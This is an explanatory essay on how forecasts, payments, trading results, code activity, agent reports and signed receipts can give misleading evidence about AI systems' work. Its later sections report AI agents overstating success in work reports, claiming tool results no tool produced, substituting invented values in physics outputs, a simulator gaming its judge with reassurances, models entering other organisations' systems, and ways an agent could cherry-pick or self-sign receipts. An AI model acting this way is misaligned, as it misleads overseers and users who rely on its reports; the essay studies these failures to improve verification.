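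Large forecasting tests often use a model to look up the answers. In earlier work, Paleka and colleagues found that one such method gave the wrong answer for between 1% and 5% of questions. Suppose a set of events all happen, but the model wrongly records 3% of them as not having happened. A forecaster would then get the best expected Brier score by giving each event a 97% chance. A forecast of 99% would have the same expected score as one of 95%, although 99% is closer to the truth. If the same model also made the forecasts, it may misread a vague question in the same way both times, and its forecast would then be checked against its own misreading.

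The outcome of a forecast can come too late to be useful. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, and its developer may replace it soon afterwards. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that most of the resolved questions had short horizons. A good score on those questions is weak evidence about a forecast for 2036.

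An engineer can sometimes shorten the wait. If the greenhouse sensor takes a reading every minute instead of every ten, the cell will run down much sooner. This tests how much charge the cell can deliver, but not how much it loses by standing in the cold for two winters.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A grower who reads that there is a 90% chance of frost may turn on the greenhouse heater. If the forecast is judged by whether the plants were damaged, it will look wrong because the grower used it to protect them. People can also react to a forecast in a way that makes it come true.

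This breaks the proof that honesty gives the best score, because the proof assumed that reporting p does not change q. Suppose a widely read system forecasts whether a small bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money in response. In this invented case, the probability of failure is:

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

If the system forecasts 50%, the probability of failure becomes 50%. The forecast is exactly right, but its expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the system forecasts 100%, failure becomes 90% likely and the expected score improves to 0.10. A forecast of 0% also has an expected score of 0.10, because it makes failure only 10% likely. Extreme forecasts therefore score better because they make the outcome easier to predict, and the expected score is the same whether the forecast saves the bank or ruins it. A developer who selected systems only by their scores could choose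 one that does either.

Keeping the forecasts secret until the outcome is known removes this effect from a test. But people usually want forecasts so that they can act on them, and such a test doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would be if people acted on them.

### Failures too rare to see

Waiting can also show how often something fails, if there are enough chances for it to fail. Suppose the greenhouse sensor's software resumes correctly after 300 simulated power cuts out of 300. If r is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when r is about 1%:

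0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

After 300 trials without a failure, the usual conclusion is that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n. With 500 sensors in use and ten power cuts a year at each greenhouse, a 1% rate would mean 50 failures a year. If the true rate were one in a thousand, 300 trials would show no failures 74% of the time, so a clean record doesn't distinguish well between a good design and an excellent one. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

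Crashes with injuries are rare, but driverless cars have driven enough miles to measure how often they happen. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026, and Fortune reported the analysis in November. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. A reduction of 841 crashes, or 82%, implies about 1,025 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. Chance might move a count of 185 by about 27 in either direction, which is far less than the difference of 841.

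The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of uncertainty. The figure of 1,025 is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It depends on how well the analysis matches the roads and accounts for unreported crashes. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but cautions that they depend on the method.

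An independent study also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The two studies' percentages differ partly because they cover different distances and kinds of crash.

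More severe crashes are rarer, so they take longer to measure. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's figure for serious crashes, which is necessarily based on fewer events than a figure for all crashes. Even 271 million miles is not much for measuring deaths, because US roads have only a little over one per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driving that distance without a death would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the national average.

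Waymo also updates its software, so these miles cover many versions. An update could introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed, and measuring how often a rare fault occurs would take many millions of new miles.

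## What does a payment show?

Running the greenhouse sensor for two years will show whether its coin cell lasts, but not whether anybody would pay $30 for the sensor. The company finds out when a grower buys one. Her payment shows that she gave up $30 for the sensor based on what she knew that day. She had probably read the product page, but she had no way to know how the sensor would perform in her greenhouse in January.

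If V is what the sensor turns out to be worth to her, p is the price, and she chose freely and sensibly, then:

E[V | what she knew] ≥ p

The payment therefore shows that she expected to get at least that much value. It doesn't show how much she got, or how much more she would have paid. The record is the same whether a grower would have paid $31 or $300. Economists call the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price she does pay *consumer surplus*. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI gave US consumers an estimated $172 billion of consumer surplus a year by early 2026, which sales figures don't include.

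### Ratings and clicks

Clicking on something or giving it five stars takes a few seconds, so people do both with things they would never buy. If 1,000 people click on an advertisement for the sensor and five buy it, the clicks mostly measure curiosity.

Ratings are also cheap to fake, so payment is better evidence than praise, but only when the buyer loses the money. An agent could write 100 glowing reviews of its own sensor for almost nothing, while 100 purchases would cost $3,000. If the agent controls both the buyers' accounts and the shop, however, the $3,000 comes back to it, and with a 3% card fee the fake purchases would cost only $90.

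A rating can still reflect experience with the product that the payment doesn't. A grower who rates the sensor after a winter has used it, but when she paid she had only read about it. Shops that accept ratings only from confirmed buyers get some of the benefit of both.

Clients on the freelance platform Upwork have come to rely less on such signals. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers there from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and client ratings together became about 7.8% worse at predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, while the hourly rate became a better predictor. Clients may have decided that a cheaper freelancer with an AI system would be good enough, so the change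 doesn't show that the ratings had become less truthful.

### After the sale

Later events show what the buyer thought once she had the sensor:

| Event | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | She wanted her money back after seeing the sensor | Many unhappy buyers never ask, and some sellers refund anyone who does |
| Warranty claim | The sensor failed in use, as far as she could tell | She may have dropped it |
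| Repeat purchase | She paid again after using the first one | The first one may have broken |
| Renewal of a subscription | She kept paying | She may have forgotten to cancel |

A repeat purchase is usually the most informative of these, because the buyer has used the product and pays for it again. It also takes the longest to appear. The sensor's specification requires 500 sales in six months, which is too short for most growers to get through a winter and order more. The specification doesn't mention refunds either, so the company would meet it even if 200 of the 500 buyers returned their sensors.

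### Freelance jobs and their old prices

The Remote Labor Index, a test of AI systems on freelance work, includes a measure called "dollars earned", although no client paid for any of the AI systems' work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed projects, including animations, product designs and floor plans. Most came from freelancers, who received an average of $41 for each sample of past work. A sample consisted of the client's instructions and files, the finished product and the original price as the freelancer reported it. For 33 projects found elsewhere online, the creators said what their labour had been worth.

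AI agents then received the same instructions and files. Three people compared each result with the professional's version and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. If at least two said yes, the system was credited with the project's original price. The best system at the time, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but was credited with $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The jobs it completed were therefore cheaper than average.

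Newer models do much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges accepted 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's work, 8.3% of Opus 4.8's and 6.3% of GPT-5.5's. The center also tried an AI judge calibrated on older models, which accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, between two and three times as much as the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

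The human judges are better, but their approval is still not a payment. They spent about 11 minutes on each comparison in the original study and risked no money. A real client might be stricter because he has to use the result, or more lenient because he can ask for changes. The projects also exclude work that requires talking to the client and work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two similar tests are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can take over whole digital professions.

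The old prices come from a market in which people did the work. They averaged about $630 a project, while the center's spending limit for Fable 5 was $150. If any client could get acceptable work for $150, few would keep paying $630, so "dollars earned" would overstate what the system could charge.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had paying customers. Anthropic worked with the testing company Andon Labs to have Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Their payments were real but showed only that they would buy the cubes below cost.

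In the second phase, newer models could see what each item had cost and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A second agent acted as chief executive and cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, counting discounts alone would have made the chief executive look much stricter than it was. Overnight, the two agents congratulated each other on having made $527 plus an "infinite pipeline", but at most the $527 could have been money received.

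The customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, who enjoyed testing the shop and eventually grew tired of haggling with it. Some of the improvement may have come from the customers rather than the models. People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, work that an ordinary shop has to pay for. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were less friendly customers and manipulated the AI vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

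Andon Labs has since tested whether AI systems can sell to strangers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, but made no sales.

Over only 77 hours, the ranking in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* favoured systems that spent little. A business called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, while Exhibit Volume made none and lost $18. Santa Picked Up lost more money, but its sales are better evidence that somebody wants the product. Having no sales in 77 hours is weak evidence that nobody does. If 2% of visitors to a website would buy, there is still a 13% chance that the first 100 visitors all leave without buying.

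Early sales can be just as misleading. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks of an AI-run café in Stockholm. Any new café attracts curious people, and one with an AI manager probably attracts more, so two busy weeks don't show how many customers will come back.

### Skill and luck in trading

Trading also puts money at stake, though nobody is paying for the system's work. Another trader takes the opposite side of each bet, and the system profits only if it is right more often than the price implies. If a contract costs 80 cents and pays $1, a trader has to win more than 80% of such bets to make money, so one who wins 70% will lose money.

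*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market, for 57 days from 12 January 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Their ranking changed during the trial. On 6 February a version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5%, and an article written then could have presented it as a successful trader, but by 9 March it was down 20.0%.

The models also traded on Polymarket from 9 February, where they lost only 1.1% on average. A sixth model had the best result because it made no trades. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85%, more than GLM-4.7, which won 10.5% and lost 0.09%.

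The formula for how many questions a forecasting test needs also gives a rough idea of how long a trading record has to be. If m is a trader's true average daily gain and s is the standard deviation of the daily results, the number of days needed to detect the gain is about:

n = (2.8 × s / m)²

Suppose a skilled trader gains 0.1% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2%. Then n is 56², or 3,136 days, more than eight years. After 57 days her expected gain is 5.7%, but the standard deviation of her total is about 15%, so she has roughly a 35% chance of having lost money. Over the same period, a trader with no skill and no costs has about a one in six chance of gaining more than 15%. If six such traders have independent results, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them gains that much.

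Six losses out of six are harder to put down to luck, although the models traded the same kinds of contract over the same weeks, so their results were not independent. Trading costs are a likelier explanation. If the best offer to sell a contract is 50 cents and the best offer to buy it is 48, a trader who buys and immediately sells loses 4% of her money. A system can therefore forecast as well as the market and still lose money. The six models made 2,916 trades between them on Kalshi. Arora and Malpani (2026) also found, in *PredictionMarketBench*, that trading a lot can lose money through costs and bad bets, though they used recorded market data and no real stakes.

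The result also depends on the software around the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared several trading agents in live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that agent design, such as how the agent handled risk and memory, mattered more than the choice of model. A trading profit or loss is a result of the whole system, including any limits people set on the size of its bets.

### More code, but no more downloads

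Two outside checks can both be accurate and still give very different impressions of the same work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two groups' output changed. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. The combined effects were:

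| Measure | Output with the AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, which the researchers measure by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Only the first figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for them. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

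Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so when they were about to be busy anyway. To estimate how much this timing could matter, Demirer and colleagues also looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. Their commits settled about 23% higher. Even if timing caused that whole increase, it would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for agents that work alongside the developer.

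The researchers attribute most of the gap between commits and releases to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch. They also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome browser extensions also increased. But total use of each month's new releases over their first three months stayed flat or fell in all three stores.

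On iPhones, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not give people products better suited to them, but the ratings don't establish this. If the number of new apps rose from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200, even as their share fell from 21% to 14%. More people could then be finding an app that suits them, even if total use stayed the same.

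The figures show that more code is poor evidence of more use. The new apps may be worse, or good ones may go unnoticed because users' attention is limited. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't separate these two explanations.

The figures are even less informative about payment. Most downloads are free, and the researchers had only the number of ratings for iPhone apps. An app for commercial growers that 50 people buy at $200 each brings in $10,000, while a free game with 50,000 downloads may bring in nothing. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which has no download count but may save those companies a lot of money.

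### When buyers can't judge the quality

In *The Market for “Lemons”* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed that hidden quality can stop sales altogether. Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price, p. Owners sell only if their car is worth less than p to them, so up to a price of $2,000 the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner. To a buyer it is worth:

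1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

At any such price, the average car on sale is worth less than the buyer pays for it. A higher price doesn't help, because the average car is never worth more than $1,500 to a buyer. Buyers who understand this won't buy, even though many of the cars are good. A lack of sales is therefore weak evidence against a product whose quality buyers can't see.

A warranty can help, because a seller who knows that the sensors are bad has a reason not to offer one. If the seller promises to refund the $30 when a sensor fails within two years, and 5% fail, the promise costs $1.50 per sensor. If 60% fail, it costs $18. This works only if the seller expects to still be in business in two years, and an agent can open an online shop in an afternoon and close it as quickly.

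A warranty also works only if the buyer notices the failure. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) that buyers of some services never notice. They called the qualities these buyers can't judge *credence qualities*, and gave the example of a surgeon who removes an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she can't tell whether she needed the operation.

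Much of the work people now give AI systems is hard for the buyer to judge, even after it is done. Suppose a company pays an agent to look for security flaws in its software, and the agent reports none. If a year passes without an attack, the software may be secure, or nobody may have tried to break in. The company may renew the contract in either case. Its renewal shows that it is satisfied with the reports, but someone else would have to test the software to find out whether they were right.

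### Costs that the buyer doesn't bear

Even when a buyer is right about what she is getting, her payment doesn't show whether the product harms other people. Suppose the sensor's radio interferes with the remote control for a neighbour's garage door. The neighbour, who had no say in the sale, has to get out of the car to open the door, but all 500 sales would still look like successes because the buyers got what they paid for.

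Sales figures also leave out the cost of a subsidy. If each sensor costs $18 to make and the company sells it for $10, then 500 sales show that growers expect it to be worth at least $10, but not that anyone would pay enough to keep the company in business.

### Money that comes back to the seller

Suppose the company can't find enough growers, so it lends a garden shop $15,000 to buy 500 sensors. The company records $15,000 in sales, but the money it received is the money it lent. If the shop has to repay the loan whether or not the sensors sell, its order is still decent evidence of demand, because the shop bears the risk. If the shop has to repay only when a grower buys a sensor, the order shows little more than that the shop had room to stock them. Any evidence of demand would come later, from growers' purchases.

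The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Suppose a chip maker invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. This makes the sales weaker evidence of demand, but the chips are still real, and the AI company may have plenty of customers who pay with their own money.

Even when customers pay with their own money, a company's reported revenue depends on how it counts the payments. If a garden shop sells a sensor for $30 and passes $20 to the company that makes it, that company could report $30 in revenue and treat the shop's $10 as an expense, or report $20 in revenue, with the same profit either way.

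For 500 sensors sold this way, the first method gives revenue of $15,000 and the second gives $10,000, though the growers paid the same amount in both cases. If a rival sold 500 sensors through shops on the same terms but used the other method, a reader comparing the revenue figures could mistake a difference in accounting for a difference in demand.

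## How does an outside result get lost or replaced on the way back?

A revenue figure can mislead even when every payment behind it is genuine, because somebody has to calculate it from the payments. The results of other outside checks also pass through several steps before anyone reads them, and a generative system often performs some of those steps itself.

### From the event to the reader

Suppose the agent cuts the power to the greenhouse sensor 300 times, and the software fails to resume three times. The result might reach the company's manager like this:

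| Step | In this example | How the account can part from the event |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The software fails to resume after 3 of 300 power cuts | |
| Instrument | A test program looks for a new reading after each cut | It mistakes an old reading for a new one |
| Log | 297 lines end in "resumed" and 3 in "failed" | The disk fills up before the test ends |
| System | The agent loads part of the log | It loads only the lines that contain "resumed" |
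| Report | "Power-cut recovery works" | It leaves out the three failures |
| Reader | The manager approves the sensor for sale | She assumes that the agent tested the version on sale |

At the A-Lab, the trouble came after the instrument, when software misread X-ray patterns that may have been sound.

### Reports that overstate success

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports with records of what the agents had done before writing them. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%, and three or more in 57. The true share may be higher, because they did not count claims that the records could not settle. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs alongside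 public code, and agents may report differently on private company projects.

The researchers also studied a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Smaller shares misreported an observation, credited a result to the wrong thing or gave a faulty technical explanation. Because the set includes only errors that users noticed, less visible kinds may be more common than these shares suggest.

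Many of the false claims came from agents that had done real work and run real checks. One agent that had to update a pull request merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request didn't change. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version.

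A third agent ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code, and kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". One line read "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". That line shows that the linter ran and changed nothing, but it can appear even when the linter has found problems. A later run found a formatting error.

The tests may have been sound, but the agents claimed more in their reports than the tests had covered. This is a different problem from an agent passing a test without doing the task. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than six minutes.

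### Results from tools that never ran

An agent can also report a tool's result when no tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined runs by 13 older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. Depending on the model, 0 to 42.5% of runs ended with such a report. The true rates are probably higher, because the rule used to identify these runs missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

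The test software caused much of the problem. A model was supposed to write a request, such as one for the temperature in Mumbai, and then wait for the tool's reply, but the software did not make it wait. If the model went straight on to write a final answer, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without sending the request. The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written the request and the answer together. Qwen2.5-14B, a model anyone can download, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. The rates therefore describe these models in this software and are weak evidence about current agents in better software.

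Human readers often failed to notice the missing tool calls. Three people judged 100 runs using only a short description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They agreed closely, but this is weak evidence that they were right because they had all read the same account of each run. Gurram compared their majority verdicts with those of a program that checked which tools had run, with what inputs, and whether the answer matched the output. The two differed on 18 of the 85 runs that the program could check. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these and the people in none, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

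An agent can also receive a genuine result for the wrong request. In another experiment, Gurram's software changed one detail of an agent's first request after the agent had written it, such as replacing London with Manchester, and returned the genuine result for the changed request. When the changed request ran without an error, 71% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26% when the same models did the same tasks without interference. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and ask again. A panel of three model judges, which compared the answers with the task descriptions, put the increase in wrong answers at only about 10 percentage points.

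### Numbers from the wrong place

Readers of a research paper often see only a number or a graph, so they can easily miss that a result was replaced. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the results by writing and running their own code. In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, gave unstable results or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the output files with rough approximations or values it had typed in, instead of finding the cause.

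One agent wrote most of a program for simulating many interacting quantum particles, but it drew its graphs from a simple decay formula instead of the simulation. It had chosen the formula's constants in advance, and the values in several graphs were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions had forbidden drawing graphs this way. The files had the right format, so a format check alone would have accepted them. Qiu and colleagues could detect the problem because physicists had already reproduced each paper's results. The agents used models from early 2026 or before.

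Numbers that an agent invents may be less common than real numbers that it puts in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to trace 256 numbers in papers by AI agents back to the agents' own result files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 had the right source and 53 did not. Most of the 53 were in the files as something else:

| Where the unsupported number came from | Count |
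|---|---|
| The files, but as a different quantity or from a different experiment | 47 |
| No source in the available files | 6 |

When the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the numbers, misattribution accounted for 81% of the unsupported ones. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the cost of a quantum circuit, but in the files 1.57 was the time in seconds that a step had taken. Other papers gave a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of several. Even the six numbers without a source may have come from calculations that the agent did not save.

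An obvious way to check a number is to search the files for it, but this accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label it in the file. If C is the first set of words and E is the second, the score is:

shared words / √(words in C or E × words in C)

Suppose a report gives the sensor's "mean sleep current" as 5.2 microamperes. A file entry labeled "sleep current mean" scores 1, and one labeled "upload time" scores 0. An entry labeled "sleep current maximum" shares two words, so it scores 2/√(4 × 3), or 0.58. The checker's threshold is 0.12, so a maximum that the report presents as a mean could still pass the check.

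The checker then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values, such as 5.0 and 5.4, and certifies the original value only if it scores higher than all ten. This guards against false matches in files with so many similar numbers that almost any value would match.

The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 had the right source. However, it certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and most of those it left uncertified were also sound, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the sound numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among numbers not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were sound.

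### Tool calls that leave the wrong record

Even when an agent really makes a tool call and it runs without an error, the database may end up with the wrong record. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested this with ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system. Agents attempted 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, 20 times each, with a model playing the customer. A program then checked the final database against the task's requirements, including whether the agent had changed anything it shouldn't have. In Microsoft's example, an agent told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field stayed empty.

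In about 10% of failed attempts across 14 models, the main problem was a tool call that succeeded but left the database in the wrong state. For instance, the agent updated the wrong customer's record or set the wrong status, sometimes while reporting success. This failure is much rarer in newer models. It accounted for 28% of o3-pro's failures (about 22% of all its attempts), but only 2% of Claude Opus 5's failures (less than 1% of all its attempts).

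Opus 5 still failed a third of the time. Nearly all its failures, and about 80% of failures overall, began with a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search that the agent did not recover from. Some agents then carried on as if the action had worked.

### Simulators that add reassurance

Sometimes a generative model writes the tool's reply. A *learned environment simulator* is a model that predicts what a real environment, such as a computer or a website, would return after an agent's action. Developers train agents in these simulators so that the agents can practise without a real machine and without doing irreversible damage.

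*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a simulator trained on more than 10 million recorded sequences of actions and replies. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phones. Its prediction depends on three inputs:

predicted reply = f(description of the environment, earlier actions and replies, latest action)

The description can specify a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so a large software installation must fail. The simulator then writes the error message a full disk would produce, although there is no disk. The Qwen Team reports that adding such simulated practice produced better agents than training only in real environments.

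During part of the simulator's training, a model judge scored each predicted reply for qualities such as format, factual accuracy and consistency. The simulator learned to add assurances like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. In a transcript, these assurances look like messages from the machine, so an agent that trains on enough of them could learn to treat a failed action as a success.

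The researchers based part of the reward on programs that mark a prediction right or wrong, told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one reply was possible, and hid the simulator's reasoning from the judge. These changes reduce the reward for reassurance, but the judge's scores still counted nine times as much as the programs' results.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a newer simulator instructed to include the errors and failures the real environment would produce. It keeps a structured record of the environment's state and must cite the evidence behind each reply, some of which comes from recordings of the real environment. Its replies are still predictions, so it could miss a kind of failure that the recordings don't contain.

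Models also sometimes treat a real environment as a simulated one. In incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, models had been told that their environment was simulated. They discounted evidence that it was real and entered other organisations' systems during security tests.

### Reading the state and replaying the run

The most direct remedy is to ignore the report and check the result itself. A developer can open the pull request, and a hotel manager can open the booking. ThinkingBox does the same automatically. According to Microsoft, it uses a model judge only for requirements about wording, such as whether a reply told the traveller that a room preference was not guaranteed.

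Checking the final state also requires a specification of what that state should be. In 15 of 20 attempts at another ThinkingBox task, Qwen3.8-27B made a change that company policy forbade. It updated the room, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that the change was done. The report matched the database, so comparing the two would not have revealed the violation. The final state also may not show how it was produced, as with the physics data files that had the right format.

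Replaying a run shows whether the recorded steps produce the recorded result. Gurram replayed 10,396 stored tool results and got the same results, except for the dates in some forecasts. This worked because those tools always give the same output for the same input. The calendar tool didn't, because several runs shared one calendar and any of them could change it. The greenhouse company can replay most software tests, but not last winter or a grower's first purchase.

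Rerunning code also repeats any mistake in the method. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plotted the water balance of large river basins. The graph looked professional and its values were within a few per cent of the correct ones, but the code left out the adjustment for how much of each map cell is land. The code ran without an error, and running it again would give the same graph.

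If an agent repeats a whole task and succeeds, that doesn't show that its first attempt worked, because it may have taken different steps the second time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its ThinkingBox attempts but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks.

### Logs, receipts and custody

When nobody can inspect or replay the result, the reader needs a *provenance record*, a log or signed receipt that shows where the result came from. Something other than the agent must keep this record. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in October 2026, proposes rules for such records. The log must accept new entries but not let the agent alter old ones. The reader must also get the key for checking signatures through a channel that the agent doesn't control.

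A protected log helps only if someone compares the report with it. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that does this claim by claim. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to look for them. About 9% of its alarms were wrong, and it can't detect events missing from the log.

Even a complete and accurate log may not prevent a misunderstanding. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that lost access to one version of a climate model halfway through an analysis and substituted another. The agent logged the change correctly, but the result now came from a different set of models and meant something different. A reader who saw only the final result would not have known about the substitution.

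A receipt is a record of a single action that a reader can check without access to the original system. In Morrow and Sogomonian's draft, it contains:

- an identifier for the request, with its inputs and who made it
- the outcome that the executing system claims, and when the action finished
- the identity of the signer, a signature over the contents and the time of signing

Suppose a test service signs a receipt recording 297 successful restarts out of 300 for the sensor. If the agent changes 297 to 300, the signature will no longer match, but the signature doesn't show that the original count was right. The draft treats the outcome as the executing system's own claim and leaves the recipient to compare it with the intended outcome. If the agent signs its own receipts, a valid signature shows only that the agent made the claim.

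A receipt signed by a separate test service is good evidence that the run happened, but not that it was the right run. The service may have tested version 1.4 of the software while the company ships version 1.5. The receipt can include a fingerprint of the tested program, which is a short code calculated from its contents. The company can then compare it with the fingerprint of the version it is about to ship. Even if the fingerprints match, the test may have been the wrong one, such as 300 power cuts at room temperature for a sensor that has to restart in the cold.

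A third party can also handle several of the steps between the event and the reader. An independent laboratory could measure the board, keep it for later inspection and send the result straight to the manager. For sales, the manager can read the bank's record of payments instead of the agent's summary. Morrow and Sogomonian describe a similar arrangement for receipts, in which another organisation runs a public log and records when each receipt arrived. Anyone with access can retrieve a receipt without going through the agent.

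The laboratory or log operator may make mistakes or depend on the company for business. It also sees only what the agent submits, so the agent could make five boards and send only the best one. An agent could also run a test 20 times and publish only the receipt for the one run that passed. If the test service numbers its receipts in order, a reader who sees only number 20 will know to ask about the first 19.

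## How do the four checks compare in reliability?

Complete receipts show which checks ran and what each returned. A reader still has to decide how much to trust a pass, and that depends partly on the kind of check.

### The checks side by side

Checking a proof is a form of running code, but it has its own row in the table because its errors have different causes. A forecast check gives a false pass when a poor forecaster scores well, and a payment check gives one when a product sells for more than it is worth to its buyers.

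| Check | What fixes the result | Usual cause of a false pass | Usual cause of a false fail | Cost and delay | How far the system can influence it | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program and the machine | No test triggers the fault | A test demands something the specification doesn't, or fails at random | Cents; seconds to hours | It can choose easy tests, or edit the results if it has access | Other inputs and real conditions |
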